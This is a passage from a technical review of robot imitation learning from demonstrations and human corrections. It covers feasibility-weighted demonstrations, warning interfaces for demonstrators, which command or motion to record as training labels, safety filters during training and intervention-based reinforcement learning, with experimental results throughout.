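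The new score worked much better than the earlier one for a simulated two-legged walker whose feet had very high friction. Of the 1,100 demonstrations, 1,000 came from walkers with far less friction. The learner earned a reward of 3,144 with the new score, 227 with the earlier one and 261 with no weighting. For a one-legged hopper, the figures were 3,330, 1,916 and 3,010. The earlier score did worse than no weighting in both cases, so weighting demonstrations by a poor estimate of feasibility can be worse than not weighting them at all. In three other simulated tests, the new score's advantage over the earlier one was not statistically significant. The practice policy added less than 1% to the training steps in these simulations.

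Cao and colleagues also trained an arm restricted to three joints to put a book on a shelf, using 43 demonstrations from a seven-jointed arm and only five from the restricted one. The restricted arm could follow the seven-jointed arm's routes over the books already on the shelf, but not its routes around them. It succeeded significantly more often with their method than with the other methods.

### Learning what is possible through practice

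EF-GAIfO estimates feasibility while the learner trains, so it needs neither an inverse model nor a separate practice policy. A discriminator learns to distinguish demonstrated transitions from the learner's own. For each transition, the learner receives a reward of −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the transition was demonstrated. EF-GAIfO multiplies each demonstrated transition's influence on the discriminator by its feasibility weight w. If a transition is equally common in the demonstrations and the learner's behaviour, an ideal discriminator then gives a reward of ln(1 + w). This reward is 0.69 when w is 1 but only 0.10 when w is 0.1, so the learner gets little reward for pursuing motions that seem infeasible.

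The first two tests used a simulated point that had to travel 8 m without exceeding a speed limit. In the first, all 20 demonstrations followed nearly the same path, but half were too fast. EF-GAIfO succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 15% for the same method without weights. In the second, the demonstrations followed five paths, only two of them feasible. EF-GAIfO succeeded in 100% of trials, and the unweighted method in 50%. A weighting method designed for clumsy demonstrations succeeded in 20% of trials in both tests.

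Each figure covers 200 trials, but these came from only 20 trained policies, so 20 is the more realistic sample size. On the single path, the variation between policies is what one would expect if 18 of EF-GAIfO's policies always succeeded and two always failed, while without weights three always succeeded and 17 always failed. That difference is still large.

The average weights show how inexperience can make a possible motion look impossible:

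| Demonstrations | After 100 rounds of training | After 3,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Single path, feasible | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| Single path, infeasible | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Several paths, feasible | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Several paths, infeasible | 0.004 | 0.07 |

On the single path, feasible demonstrations started with the same average weight that infeasible ones ended with. A designer who deleted every demonstration with a weight below 0.2 after 100 rounds would have lost most of the useful data. EF-GAIfO keeps all the demonstrations and rescores them every round.

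The method's estimate of what is feasible expands in two ways. As the learner attempts new motions, the autoencoder trains on them and reconstructs similar demonstrations more accurately. The method also loosens its thresholds during training by setting them at a gradually rising percentile of the demonstrations' reconstruction errors. This may prevent a cycle in which a low weight discourages the learner from practising a motion and the lack of practice keeps the weight low. However, a percentile threshold admits some demonstrations whether or not they are feasible, which probably helps explain why the infeasible ones also gained weight.

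The robot test used a four-legged Unitree Go2 with a gripper, which had to walk to an object and pick it up. A person recorded 30 demonstrations with a handheld device and deliberately included fast reaches and steep tilts. The policies were trained in simulation, on top of an existing walking controller. In simulation, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials, depending on the object's position, compared with 35% to 42% without weights. On the real robot, it succeeded in 70% to 80% of trials, or 30 of 40 overall. The unweighted method and the one designed for clumsy demonstrations each succeeded in 6 of 40. The unweighted method tended to misalign the gripper with the object, and the other tilted the body so far that the gripper hit the ground.

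EF-GAIfO learns only what the robot's body can do. It doesn't account for terrain, obstacles or object placement, so it gives a reach that is easy in open space the same weight next to a wall.

### Warning people while they demonstrate

Weighting can only select from motions that someone has already recorded. In the gap-and-bridge example, a teacher who finds out the learner can't make the jump can demonstrate crossing the bridge instead.

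People often need feedback about what the robot can do. *HuMI* (2026) reports that when demonstrators knelt on one knee to pick up an object without a preview of the robot, 14 of 20 demonstrations included poses that the humanoid couldn't reach or that made it collide with itself. In *ARMADA* (2024), Nechyporenko, Hoque and colleagues had 15 people perform three tabletop tasks with their bare hands while wearing a headset, then replayed the motions on real robot arms. Only 1.3% of the replays succeeded. When the headset showed a virtual robot following the person's hands, 71.1% succeeded. Success fell to 33% when the team hid the virtual robot again, so people had learned some of the robot's limits but still needed to see the virtual robot.

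Part of the first increase may come from the instructions. Participants were told to move naturally in the first round, but to control the robot in the later rounds, whether or not they could see it. Everyone also did the rounds in the same order, so they had more practice by the later ones.

In *ARCap*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) added explicit warnings. A frame in the headset turns yellow when the hand moves too fast for the robot, and a controller vibrates when the virtual robot touches something in the room. They added the vibration because people judge depth poorly through a headset's cameras. The frame also marks what the robot's camera can see, which could prevent demonstrations that depend on an object hidden from the robot. *RUMI* (2026) uses a virtual robot with a handheld gripper.

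Yin and colleagues' phone needs no headset. It displays a virtual arm that is green when the motion is feasible and red when it is not. The arm turns yellow when a joint reaches 80% of its maximum speed or nears a position where the arm can no longer move freely in every direction. The phone vibrates intermittently on yellow and continuously on red. The team replayed 10 demonstrations per task and condition on a real arm:

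| Task | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a block in a bin | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tossing a block into a bin | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

These are small numbers. If the warnings had no effect, a difference as large as the one for tossing would still appear about one time in six.

The checks also raised many false alarms. When people put the block in the bin without warnings, the software classed 83% of the frames as infeasible, yet eight of the ten replays succeeded. One likely reason is that a replay starts from wherever the robot's hand is, while the checks assume a fixed base that the user places on the screen. The calculated joint angles can also jump suddenly, which looks like an impossibly fast movement. An operator who obeyed every warning would therefore avoid some motions that the robot can perform.

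A demonstration tailored to one robot can still work on another. When the warnings were based on a different seven-jointed arm, 7 of 10 replays succeeded, compared with 8 of 10 when they were based on the matching arm. The two arms are similar in design, however, so this was an easy test.

### Pictures and vibration

In a study with 15 people, Takahashi and colleagues tested warnings based on their learned models and trained a policy on each person's demonstrations. The full method, FABCO (feasibility-aware behaviour cloning from observation), uses the feasibility score both to give feedback and to select training data. In one task, people moved a thin peg from one vial to another over an obstacle, and the main problem was that they left the robot's workspace. In the other, they traced a circle five times and tended to move too fast.

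Everyone first demonstrated without feedback, then with one of three kinds of feedback, with five people in each group. One group saw their path on a screen after each attempt, coloured by feasibility. Another felt the handle vibrate during the movement, more strongly as the score fell. The third group had both. The table gives the success rates of the resulting policies on a real robot.

| Feedback | Peg | Circle |
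|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.7% |
| Visual | 78% | 60% |
| Vibration | 66% | 80% |
| Both | 90% | 88% |

Vibration worked better for the circle, where people could slow down immediately, while visual feedback worked better for the peg, where they could study the path and see where it left the workspace. With five people per group, individual differences could account for some of this, although nearly all the differences between groups were statistically significant. The comparison with no feedback is also biased in FABCO's favor, because the demonstrations without feedback always came first and the policies trained on them didn't use feasibility weights.

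In the peg task, people who received only vibration feedback produced the most feasible motions, but their policies did worse than those of the other two groups. Their movements varied more between attempts, probably because they were reacting to the handle instead of settling on one path. A teacher who tries only to raise the feasibility score can therefore make the motion harder to learn.

The participants also filled in a standard workload questionnaire. In the circle task, people with only vibration reported significantly more effort and frustration, perhaps because they had to monitor their speed constantly. People with both vibration and pictures reported less effort and frustration than those with vibration alone, and tended to find the vibration more useful than the pictures. In the peg task, the visual group was significantly more satisfied with its performance.

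### How much is due to the feedback

An earlier experiment separates the effect of feedback from that of weighting. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2025), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface*, had four people demonstrate inserting a pipette into a vial, with and without visual feedback. The average success rates of the policies were:

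| | Without weighting | With weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 46.7% | 62.5% |
| With feedback | 85.0% | 93.3% |

Feedback made a larger difference than weighting. Once people had feedback, weighting helped only one of them much, raising that person's policy from 60% to 90%. Feedback slightly increased mental demand and effort, but the only significant change in workload was that people felt they had performed better. The models behind the score required about 2.5 hours of robot movement.

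The 15-person study found similar results. With all the demonstrations from the group that had both kinds of feedback, weighting hardly changed the success rate (90% against 88% for the peg, and no change from 88% for the circle). With only the first half of those demonstrations, weighting raised success from 32% to 76% for the peg and from 36% to 64% for the circle. The first half has less data and contains people's earliest attempts, before they had adapted to the feedback. Weighting seems to matter most when many of the demonstrations are infeasible.

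The later study also replaced the graded weights of the pipette experiment with a cut-off. A step counts fully if it scores at least 0.7 and is ignored otherwise, and ten low-scoring steps in a row exclude the whole demonstration. The study's good results suggest that a cut-off can be enough when teachers have already removed most of the infeasible motions. Neither study compared the two rules directly, so the argument for graded weights is plausible but largely untested.

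### Motions that warnings cannot fix

The four tosses that failed with Yin and colleagues' warnings on all went wrong at the release, when a flick of the wrist exceeded the joints' speed limits for one or two frames (17 to 33 ms), too short a time for anyone to react. The software also averages joint speeds over five frames and waits two or three frames before changing colour, so the flick may be over before the warning starts.

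A faster warning would not solve the problem, because the block needs that speed to reach the bin. The person has to find a different throw, perhaps one that gets more of its speed from the shoulder, or move the bin closer. The robot's joints may not have been the only obstacle, because the replay software also capped the hand's speed at 0.25 m/s. A block released horizontally at that speed travels only about 11 cm while falling 1 m.

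Robots can make some throws. *HumanoidUMI* (2026) describes a humanoid that learned from demonstrations recorded without a robot to hit a target with a ball. The throw depended on accurately matching the system's delays, which a warning about joint speeds would not address.

A system can also adjust the motion as the robot performs it. *UMI-on-Air* (2025) calculates a tracking cost, the squared difference between a planned path and the path the robot's controller could follow, and steers the policy towards plans with a lower value. This can smooth out a brief spike in speed, but it can't make the robot throw harder than its motors allow.

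Warnings also leave the teacher to work out what to change. Takahashi and colleagues note that their feedback shows which parts of a motion are infeasible but not how to fix them, so people without robotics experience may need many attempts. That is acceptable for demonstrations, which people can repeat, but a supervisor who grabs the controls to prevent a crash has only one attempt and no time to study a coloured path. In that case, the system can at least store the score with the motion, as Yin and colleagues' software does for every frame, so the learner can account for it later.

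## Which action to record for training

A feasibility score shows how far to trust a stored correction, but someone still has to decide which version to store. In the earlier barrier-function example, the supervisor ordered the cart to speed up at 1 m/s² toward a wall, and the filter changed this to braking at 0.5 m/s². If the brake is worn and delivers only 80% of the commanded braking, the cart slows at 0.4 m/s². A learner could then train on the person's command (+1), the filtered command that reached the brake (−0.5) or the measured motion (−0.4).

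A policy that copies the command drives at the wall and relies on the filter to stop it. One that copies the filtered command brakes just as the cart did. One that copies the measured motion also brakes, but if it sends −0.4 to the same worn brake, the cart slows at only 0.32 m/s². A policy trained on measured motion therefore needs a controller that keeps adjusting until the machine moves as requested.

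### A target position that stands for a force

Many robot arms use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring connected it to its target position. The force is

F = k(x_c − x),

where x_c is the commanded position, x is the actual position and k is the stiffness. Suppose a plug needs a push of 20 N to click into its socket, and k is 1,000 N/m. The operator moves the target 20 mm beyond the plug, to a point inside solid plastic. The plug can't get there, but the attempt produces the 20 N.

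Recording the measured motion loses this information. While the plug is stuck, its recorded position hardly changes, so a policy trained on positions holds the arm roughly where it is. If the next recorded position is 0.5 mm further in, the arm pushes with 0.5 N.

However, the command is useful only with a similar controller. A controller with a stiffness of 3,000 N/m would produce 60 N from the same 20 mm offset. *SAIL* (2025), which makes robots work faster than their demonstrators, therefore trains on the poses the robot reached. These poses are known to be achievable, and they depend less on the teleoperation controller than the commands do.

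### Commands and measured motion compared

*Beyond State-as-Action* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two labels using the same recordings. An operator used virtual-reality equipment to guide a two-armed robot through three tasks: plugging in a cable (482 demonstrations), joining two connectors (1,044) and moving a soft package to a tray (151). The team used these demonstrations to train π0.5, a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

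They trained it in four ways. "State" used the joint positions that the robot reached, and "Command" used the operator's joint commands. "Hybrid" used commands only where a score suggested that the gap between command and motion was meaningful, and measured positions elsewhere. Command–state discrepancy weighting (CSDW) used commands throughout but gave some moments more weight. The table shows success rates over 35 runs per method for the cable task and 30 for each other task.

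| Stage reached | State | Command | Hybrid | CSDW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable aligned | 77.1% | 77.1% | 71.4% | 94.3% |
| Cable inserted | 25.7% | 60.0% | 71.4% | 94.3% |
| Connectors aligned | 26.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% | 73.3% |
| Connectors joined | 0% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 73.3% |
| Package picked up | 96.7% | 86.7% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Package placed | 80.0% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

State and Command aligned the cable equally often but differed in the next step, when the robot had to push against friction until a latch engaged. State completed this step in 9 of the 27 runs in which it aligned the cable, and Command in 21 of 27. With the connectors, State completed none of 8 and Command 10 of 11. Placing the package required no sustained push, and the four methods differed by at most two runs in 30.

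These results fit the spring explanation, although Li and colleagues note that success rates alone can't establish the mechanism. Hybrid did at least as well as Command on both insertion tasks, which suggests that the useful information is concentrated in certain parts of a demonstration. However, Hybrid's four-run lead with the cable could easily be chance.

### How the weighting works

A gap between command and motion doesn't always mean that the operator wants force. An arm moving freely also trails its target. CSDW distinguishes the two cases by looking at what happens next. For each gap, it calculates c, the share of the original request that the operator maintains, and ρ, the share of the gap that the robot then closes. A first score, called unfulfilled effort, is roughly

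X = c(1 − ρ).

The full version also ignores gaps no larger than the sensor noise, gives larger gaps more weight and reduces the score if the robot responds quickly. A second step looks further ahead and computes

E = X[1 − (1 − p)(1 − h)],

where p measures later progress in the requested direction and h is the share of the gap that remains. The score therefore stays high if the robot eventually moves or the operator keeps pushing. It falls if the operator gives up.

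The method works on joint angles, but distances are easier to picture. Suppose the target is 20 mm ahead of the robot's hand:

| What happens next | c | ρ | X | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm moves freely and reaches the target | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The operator keeps pushing and the plug moves 1 mm | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| The plug is stuck and the operator eases the target back to 5 mm ahead | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

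The weight for each moment is

w = 1 + γ(½R + ¼L + ¼C),

where γ sets the strength of the effect and the sum in brackets can't exceed 1. R is high when the robot responds to a request after a delay, L is high while E is high, and C is high when E rises or falls, for instance when the operator starts or stops pushing. Training multiplies the usual loss at each moment by w. The calculation looks into the future of the recording, so it happens before training, and the finished policy doesn't need it.

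In the connector task, the weighting helped mainly before the push. CSDW aligned the connectors in 22 runs and Command in 11, and both nearly always finished once they were aligned. Extra weight on the moments when the operator began or eased a push may have helped the robot adjust its pose. But the weights are never below 1, so they also increase the overall loss. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of emphasising particular moments.

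### When a force sensor can replace the command

Wong, Liu and Dayoub (2026), in *Beyond Implicit Force*, found a similar effect with a different model and robot. The operator moved a small leader arm and a follower arm copied it, so the leader's position was the command. Training on the follower's positions instead of the leader's reduced success at inserting a plug (with a second try allowed) from 30% to 0%, and at wiping a board from 60% to 15%. The robot tended to hover above the board.

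When the policies also received an estimate of the torque at each joint, calculated from the motor currents, those trained on the follower's positions inserted the plug 50% of the time and wiped the board 95% of the time. Those trained on commands reached 70% and 90%. Each policy had only 10 plug trials and 20 wiping trials, but the drop in wiping success and its recovery are both large.

Training on commands can teach a policy to push, but the policy also needs an input such as torque to detect when the object resists. In one task, the robot had to squash a soft bottle if air could escape and back off if it could not, but the bottle looked the same either way. The policy trained on commands without torque input squashed the open bottle every time and never backed off from the closed one. With torque as an input, it acted correctly in 60% of trials with the open bottle and 80% with the closed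 one.

If a person teaches by moving the robot's hand, there is no command to record. *DexForce* (2025) constructs one by shifting the target by the measured contact force divided by a chosen stiffness. In the plug example, 20 N divided by 1,000 N/m gives back the 20 mm offset. Policies trained directly on the observed fingertip positions almost never succeeded. *KineDex* (2025) reports that without force control, a robot hand often touched an object without pressing hard enough.

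### GLIDE and the filtered command

A command to push a plug past its socket is worth copying, but in other tasks the raw command causes the failure. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, studied three tasks that people almost always failed by teleoperation: carrying a plate of eight small tomatoes with two arms, passing a marker between hands and standing it upright, and pouring wine into a glass held by a robot hand. Small differences in height between the operator's hands tilted the plate, and the tomatoes rolled off.

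Their system, GLIDE, uses a coding agent to write guardrails, short programs that alter commands before they reach the robot. The agent starts from a description of the task and the existing teleoperation code. After every ten attempts, it studies the videos and logs and revises the guardrails. With the marker, for example, an early version made the robot too sluggish. After the agent fixed that, the robot got the marker upright in nine of the next ten attempts but knocked it over on release. The agent then added a release phase in which the hand holds still, opens slowly and withdraws straight up.

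The guardrails do more than replace a command with the nearest allowed one. For the plate, they move both hands as a pair, and for the wine, they amplify the operator's wrist rotation. The success rates for collecting demonstrations, over ten attempts each, were:

| Method | Tomatoes | Marker | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrails | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Guardrails written by an expert | 20% | 60% | 60% |
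| GLIDE's best guardrails | 70% | 90% | 90% |

Refinement was essential for the wine, where the first two versions never succeeded.

Song and colleagues then trained π0.5 on the filtered commands. A policy that copied the raw commands would learn the uneven hand heights that the guardrails had removed. They tested each policy with and without the guardrails, again ten times per task:

| Training data | Guardrails in use | Tomatoes | Marker | Wine |
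|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered teleoperation | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unfiltered teleoperation | Yes | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| GLIDE, successes only | No | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| GLIDE, successes only | Yes | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| GLIDE, successes and failures | No | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| GLIDE, successes and failures | Yes | 70% | 60% | 60% |

Including failed attempts raised success in all three tasks while the guardrails were on. This is plausible, since an attempt that ends in a spill may still contain a good grasp and lift. But the gains were only one or two runs in ten, and the failures added 8 to 30 demonstrations per task, so some of the benefit may come from having more data.

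The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of label, because the policies trained on unfiltered data learned from different, mostly failed attempts. A direct test would train one policy on the raw commands and another on the filtered commands from the same guarded sessions.

### Why filtered labels can still produce unsafe actions

A racing simulation comes closer to that direct test. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, trained networks to copy a fast automatic driver that broke the safety limits in 31 of 120 runs, by leaving the track or turning more than 90° away from its direction. A safety filter prevented all of these violations. The networks then drove without a filter:

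| Training target | Runs with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's commands | 55 of 360 | 5.144 s |
| The driver's filtered commands | 24 of 360 | 5.189 s |
| The driver's commands, with corrections toward projected actions | 7 of 720 | 5.139 s |

Filtered labels more than halved the rate of violations, but many remained because even a small error in reproducing a filtered label can be unsafe. In the cart example, where the filter requires at least 0.5 m/s² of braking, it changes any weaker command to exactly 0.5, so the label lies on the edge of the safe range. A network that misses by 0.1 will brake at 0.4 or 0.6. The usual squared error treats these as equally bad, although only 0.4 is unsafe.

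Cao and Borrelli's method corrects the network based on its own actions. After each training step toward the driver's command, it takes up to eight safety steps, each of which trains the network toward the safe action nearest its current output. For example, if 0.5 is the lowest safe action, an output of 0.4 gets a target of 0.5 and an output of 0.6 gets no correction.

If the target is recalculated at every safety step and each step consistently moves the network's actions toward the safe range, their distance from that range after K steps is at most ρᴷ times the original distance, for some ρ below 1. With fixed targets, the corresponding guarantee holds only if the network can reproduce every target exactly. In the racing test, fixed targets led to 44 violations in 720 runs.

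However, the racing networks didn't meet the proof's conditions. The filter changed only 6% to 7.5% of the actions, and each correction mostly affected actions that were already safe. The improvement came mainly through the data. As in DAgger, the examples came from states that the network itself reached, so a safer network collected safer examples. When Cao and Borrelli trained new networks by plain copying on one such collection, 13 of 360 runs had violations, compared with 110 for a collection from ordinary training. They still consider a filter a sensible fallback, since their guarantees cover only the states in the training data.

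### Policies that depend on their filter

A filter that stays on during training can hide a policy's mistakes. In the wall example, the brake receives the same command, −0.5, whether the learner outputs +1 or −0.5. If the reward depends only on the result, both outputs earn the same reward, so training does not favor the safe one.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this with a simulated drone that learned by reinforcement learning to fly a figure of eight. Their remedy was to subtract α(u_p − u)² from the reward, where u_p is the policy's action, u is the filtered one and α sets the size of the penalty. With α = 1, the order to speed up toward the wall would lose 2.25 points. The highest possible score for the drone was 250, and the policies averaged:

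| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| With filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| With filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| With filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Without filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |

A large enough penalty removed the drop in score with almost no loss of performance. The filter was still needed, because every policy broke some limits without it.

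The reinforcement learning algorithm also restricts which action a system can store. On-policy algorithms learn only from the current policy's own choices, so the system must store the action the policy proposed, together with the result of executing the filtered action. Off-policy algorithms can learn from anyone's actions, so the system may store the filtered action as if an expert had chosen it.

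Training on filtered actions doesn't prevent dependence on guardrails either. The GLIDE policy that carried the tomatoes in 70% of trials failed every time without its guardrails.

Dependence may be acceptable if the filter always stays on. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, recommend using the same filter in training and deployment. They prove that with a perfect filter, which never changes a safe action, the best policies for the filtered game are also the best among all safe policies. In a simulated contest between four-legged robots, their method won more often than eight alternatives. But a learned filter is never quite perfect, and a policy that depends on one may act unsafely if the filter fails.

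A filter added only after training can push a robot into situations that its training did not cover. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), a control barrier function often did this. A filter that only slowed the robot along its planned path avoided the problem, and its success rate in simulation was 51% higher.

### Labels during a gradual takeover

The machinery for taking control can also distort a correction. When a person takes over a robot hand with 20 joints, the person's fingers are rarely in the same position as the robot's, and an immediate switch would make the robot's fingers jump. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, therefore blend the commands over 2 seconds:

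q = (1 − s/2)·q_hold + (s/2)·q_live,

where s is the time since the takeover in seconds, q_hold is the last command before it and q_live is the operator's current command. If a finger joint was at 10° and the operator holds theirs at 50°, the robot receives 20° after half a second.

The team records 50° as the label, although the robot never received that command at that moment. A label of 20° would teach the policy to imitate the blending, which has nothing to do with the task. But the live command can also be a bad label if the operator spends the first second matching the robot's pose. So before the operator takes control, the system returns the robot to a point up to 5 seconds earlier and shows the operator both hands so that they can line up their fingers.

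After the full training, which also included reinforcement learning for some tasks, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials of each of five tasks with a marker pen. Those results don't show how much the choice of label contributed.

### Keeping the operator's path but not the pace

People often slow down when they make fine adjustments. Suppose a policy moves a robot's hand 10 mm per step toward the wrong side of a socket. The operator takes over and guides the hand to the right place at 2 mm per step. A policy that copies these small steps learns the right direction, but it also learns to move at the operator's slower speed.

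Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, leave the original policy unchanged and train a small network to add a correction to its actions. For each moment of a takeover, they measure the length of the step that the policy wanted to make, then find the point that far along the path the operator took. The label is

p − a_b,

where p is that point and a_b is the position the policy asked for. In the socket example, p is where the operator's hand arrived five steps later. If less than 10 mm of the path remains, p is the operator's last commanded position.

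The team tested these pace-aligned labels in a simulation where a robot had to place a soft pad on a target. The original policy succeeded 57.5% of the time. Corrections at the operator's own pace raised this to 77.5%, and pace-aligned ones to 95.0%. The pad also overlapped the target more (80.4% instead of 47.3%). On a real robot, two hours of takeovers raised success at inserting plugs from 10.0% to 53.3%, while HG-DAgger reached 20.0% with the same amount of human work.

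The operator's pace matters in some tasks, although Guo and colleagues regard it as a side effect of teleoperation. In the GLIDE experiment, the marker fell over unless the hand opened slowly. The path also consists almost entirely of measured positions, so it may lose the force of a sustained push, even though the method improved plug insertion overall.

### Choosing a label

The right label depends on why the command and the motion differ. No single experiment covers all the cases, so these recommendations combine evidence from different robots and tasks.

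| Cause of the difference | Label to use | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| An object blocks the motion and the person wants to push | Command | The controller keeps the same stiffness |
| The arm lags in free space, or the controller or speed will change | Measured motion | The new controller follows positions accurately |
| A filter prevented a failure | Filtered command | The filter stays on, or training also corrects the policy's own unsafe actions |
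| The system blended two commands during a takeover | The person's live command | The person lined up with the robot first |
| The person moved slowly only because of the controls | The person's path at the policy's pace | Speed doesn't affect the result |
| The person used information that the robot lacks | None of these | The robot needs better sensors or a different demonstration |

If a brake or motor reaches its limit, the raw and clipped commands produce the same motion on the same machine. The choice of which to record matters if someone later fits a stronger brake, because only the raw command shows how hard the supervisor wanted to stop.

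One demonstration can also need different labels for different stages, such as measured motion while the arm carries a plug and commands while it pushes the plug in. Li and colleagues recommend keeping the original commands and measured states alongside any processed labels. If a team uses a filter, it should save the filter's output too, because one version usually isn't enough to reconstruct the others.

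## Inferring what the person wanted

Saving every version of a correction does not establish what the person wanted. A supervisor who orders the cart to stop at a line may care about the line itself or about a box just past it. If the order is infeasible, the learner needs some idea of its purpose to find another action that serves it. Some learning methods use only the fact that a person intervened, while others try to infer the person's goal, their beliefs about the machine and the options they had.

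### Learning only from the moment of intervention

Noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. This is a poor demonstration of driving, but it shows that the car was already doing something wrong. RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) therefore gives a reward of −1 to the action just before each intervention and 0 to every other action. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to minimize interventions.

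RLIF suits infeasible corrections. Suppose a supervisor orders a stop whenever the cart is 1 m from the line and still moving at 2 m/s. A learner that copies the order learns to brake at 1 m, which is too late. Now suppose the cart learns with RLIF and makes a decision every half second. If it holds its speed at 2 m from the line, the supervisor intervenes at the next decision and the cart earns −1. If it brakes fully at 2 m, it stops at the line and earns 0. After trying both, it learns to brake at 2 m, although nobody demonstrated this.

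Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on simulated robots with teachers of varying skill. Each teacher decided when to intervene using a value function, which estimates the total reward that would follow from an action. If the estimate for the teacher's action exceeded the estimate for the policy's action by more than a margin δ, the teacher usually intervened (with a probability of 95%, for instance), and otherwise rarely did. In another version, the teacher intervened at random. A score of 100 matches the performance of a reference expert.

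| Task | Teacher's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF's policies performed far better than the weak teachers. But a teacher who acts badly can still have a good value function, and RLIF did worse when Luo and colleagues made that function less accurate. The results therefore apply to a person with good judgement but little skill, and are little evidence about someone who lacks both.

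The theory has the same condition. Luo and colleagues prove that the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

min(shortfall of the reference policy, shortfall of the teacher) + δε/(1 − γ).

The reference policy is the policy that the value function evaluates, ε is how often the learned policy disagrees with the reference policy or the teacher (whichever it disagrees with more often), and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The corresponding limit for DAgger replaces the minimum with the teacher's shortfall. A tolerant supervisor weakens both guarantees. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, a margin of 0.5 adds 5 points to the possible shortfall, out of a maximum total reward of 100. A lower limit doesn't guarantee a better result on a particular task. With the strongest walking teacher, a version of HG-DAgger with random interventions at 85% of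 steps scored 113, slightly more than RLIF.

After 20 minutes of training on a real robot arm, with a person supervising through a 3D mouse, RLIF succeeded every time at inserting a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

RLIF depends on people intervening more when the policy is doing worse, but the supervisors in Wang and colleagues' study tended to do the reverse. When they did not correct a failing robot, RLIF would treat this as approval, and their unnecessary corrections would penalise more and more good actions as the policy improved. A learner can also avoid interventions by standing still, unless the supervisor intervenes when it does that too. Late interventions should do less harm, because if a mistake reliably leads to an intervention two seconds later, reinforcement learning can trace the penalty back to the mistake.

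### Takeovers of mixed quality

RLIF's reward does not depend on how well the person acts after taking over. On a humanoid robot, how well the person acts can change within a single takeover. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes operators who control a humanoid with a headset and motion capture. They have to match the robot's pose before taking over, and even skilled operators often begin by hesitating or pulling a hand back. The paper attributes this to causes including imperfect retargeting, joint limits and the lack of touch. It calls this initial period the adaptation stage, which ends when the operator starts to make clear progress.

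The robot receives a reward of −1 at every time step, which favours speed. It receives a further penalty of 500 points if it fails on its own, and the same penalty at the end of the adaptation stage. The robot's mistakes and the operator's first hesitant movements therefore both lead to a penalty, but the recovery that follows does not.

A neural network then learns the value of each situation. The average outcome would be a poor guide, because similar situations lead to a good recovery in one recording and a failure in another. ROVE gives outcomes above its current estimate a weight of τ and those below it a weight of 1 − τ. Suppose half the recordings from some situation succeed at a cost of 100 points and half fail at a cost of 500. The average is −300. With τ = 0.9, the estimate v satisfies

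0.9(−100 − v) = 0.1(v + 500),

which gives v = −140, much closer to the good outcome. Action sequences that improve most on this estimate (the top 30%) get a positive label and the rest a negative one. The policy trains on both, with the label as an extra input, and when the robot is working the system steers the policy towards the positive kind. The value network also learns from videos of people doing the tasks with their own hands.

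Over three rounds of data collection, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping marks off a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied the takeovers in full, did worse on both tasks than the policy it started from, and its robot often hesitated.

The placement of the penalty may matter too. With all other settings equal, success at the whiteboard was 65% (13 of 20 runs) with the penalty at the end of the adaptation stage and 50% (10 of 20) with it at the start of the takeover, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper recommends placing the boundary late if in doubt, because a late boundary loses a few good actions while an early one rewards bad ones. This assumes that the operator recovers the task. If the robot's body makes recovery impossible, the recording has no good part to learn from.

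### Treating a correction as a set of acceptable actions

Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, make more use of the action the person chose, without treating it as exactly right. Their method is called CLIC (contrastive policy learning from interactive corrections). It interprets each correction as a set of acceptable actions that includes the person's action, a_h, and excludes the robot's, a_r. The set can be a ball around a_h with radius

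(1 − ε)·|a_h − a_r|,

or a cone that opens in the direction from a_r to a_h, with its tip at

(1 − ε)·a_r + ε·a_h.

The designer chooses the width of the cone and the value of ε, which is between 0 and 1. Training raises the total probability that the policy assigns to actions in the set. As corrections accumulate, the policy moves towards actions that lie in all the sets for similar situations.

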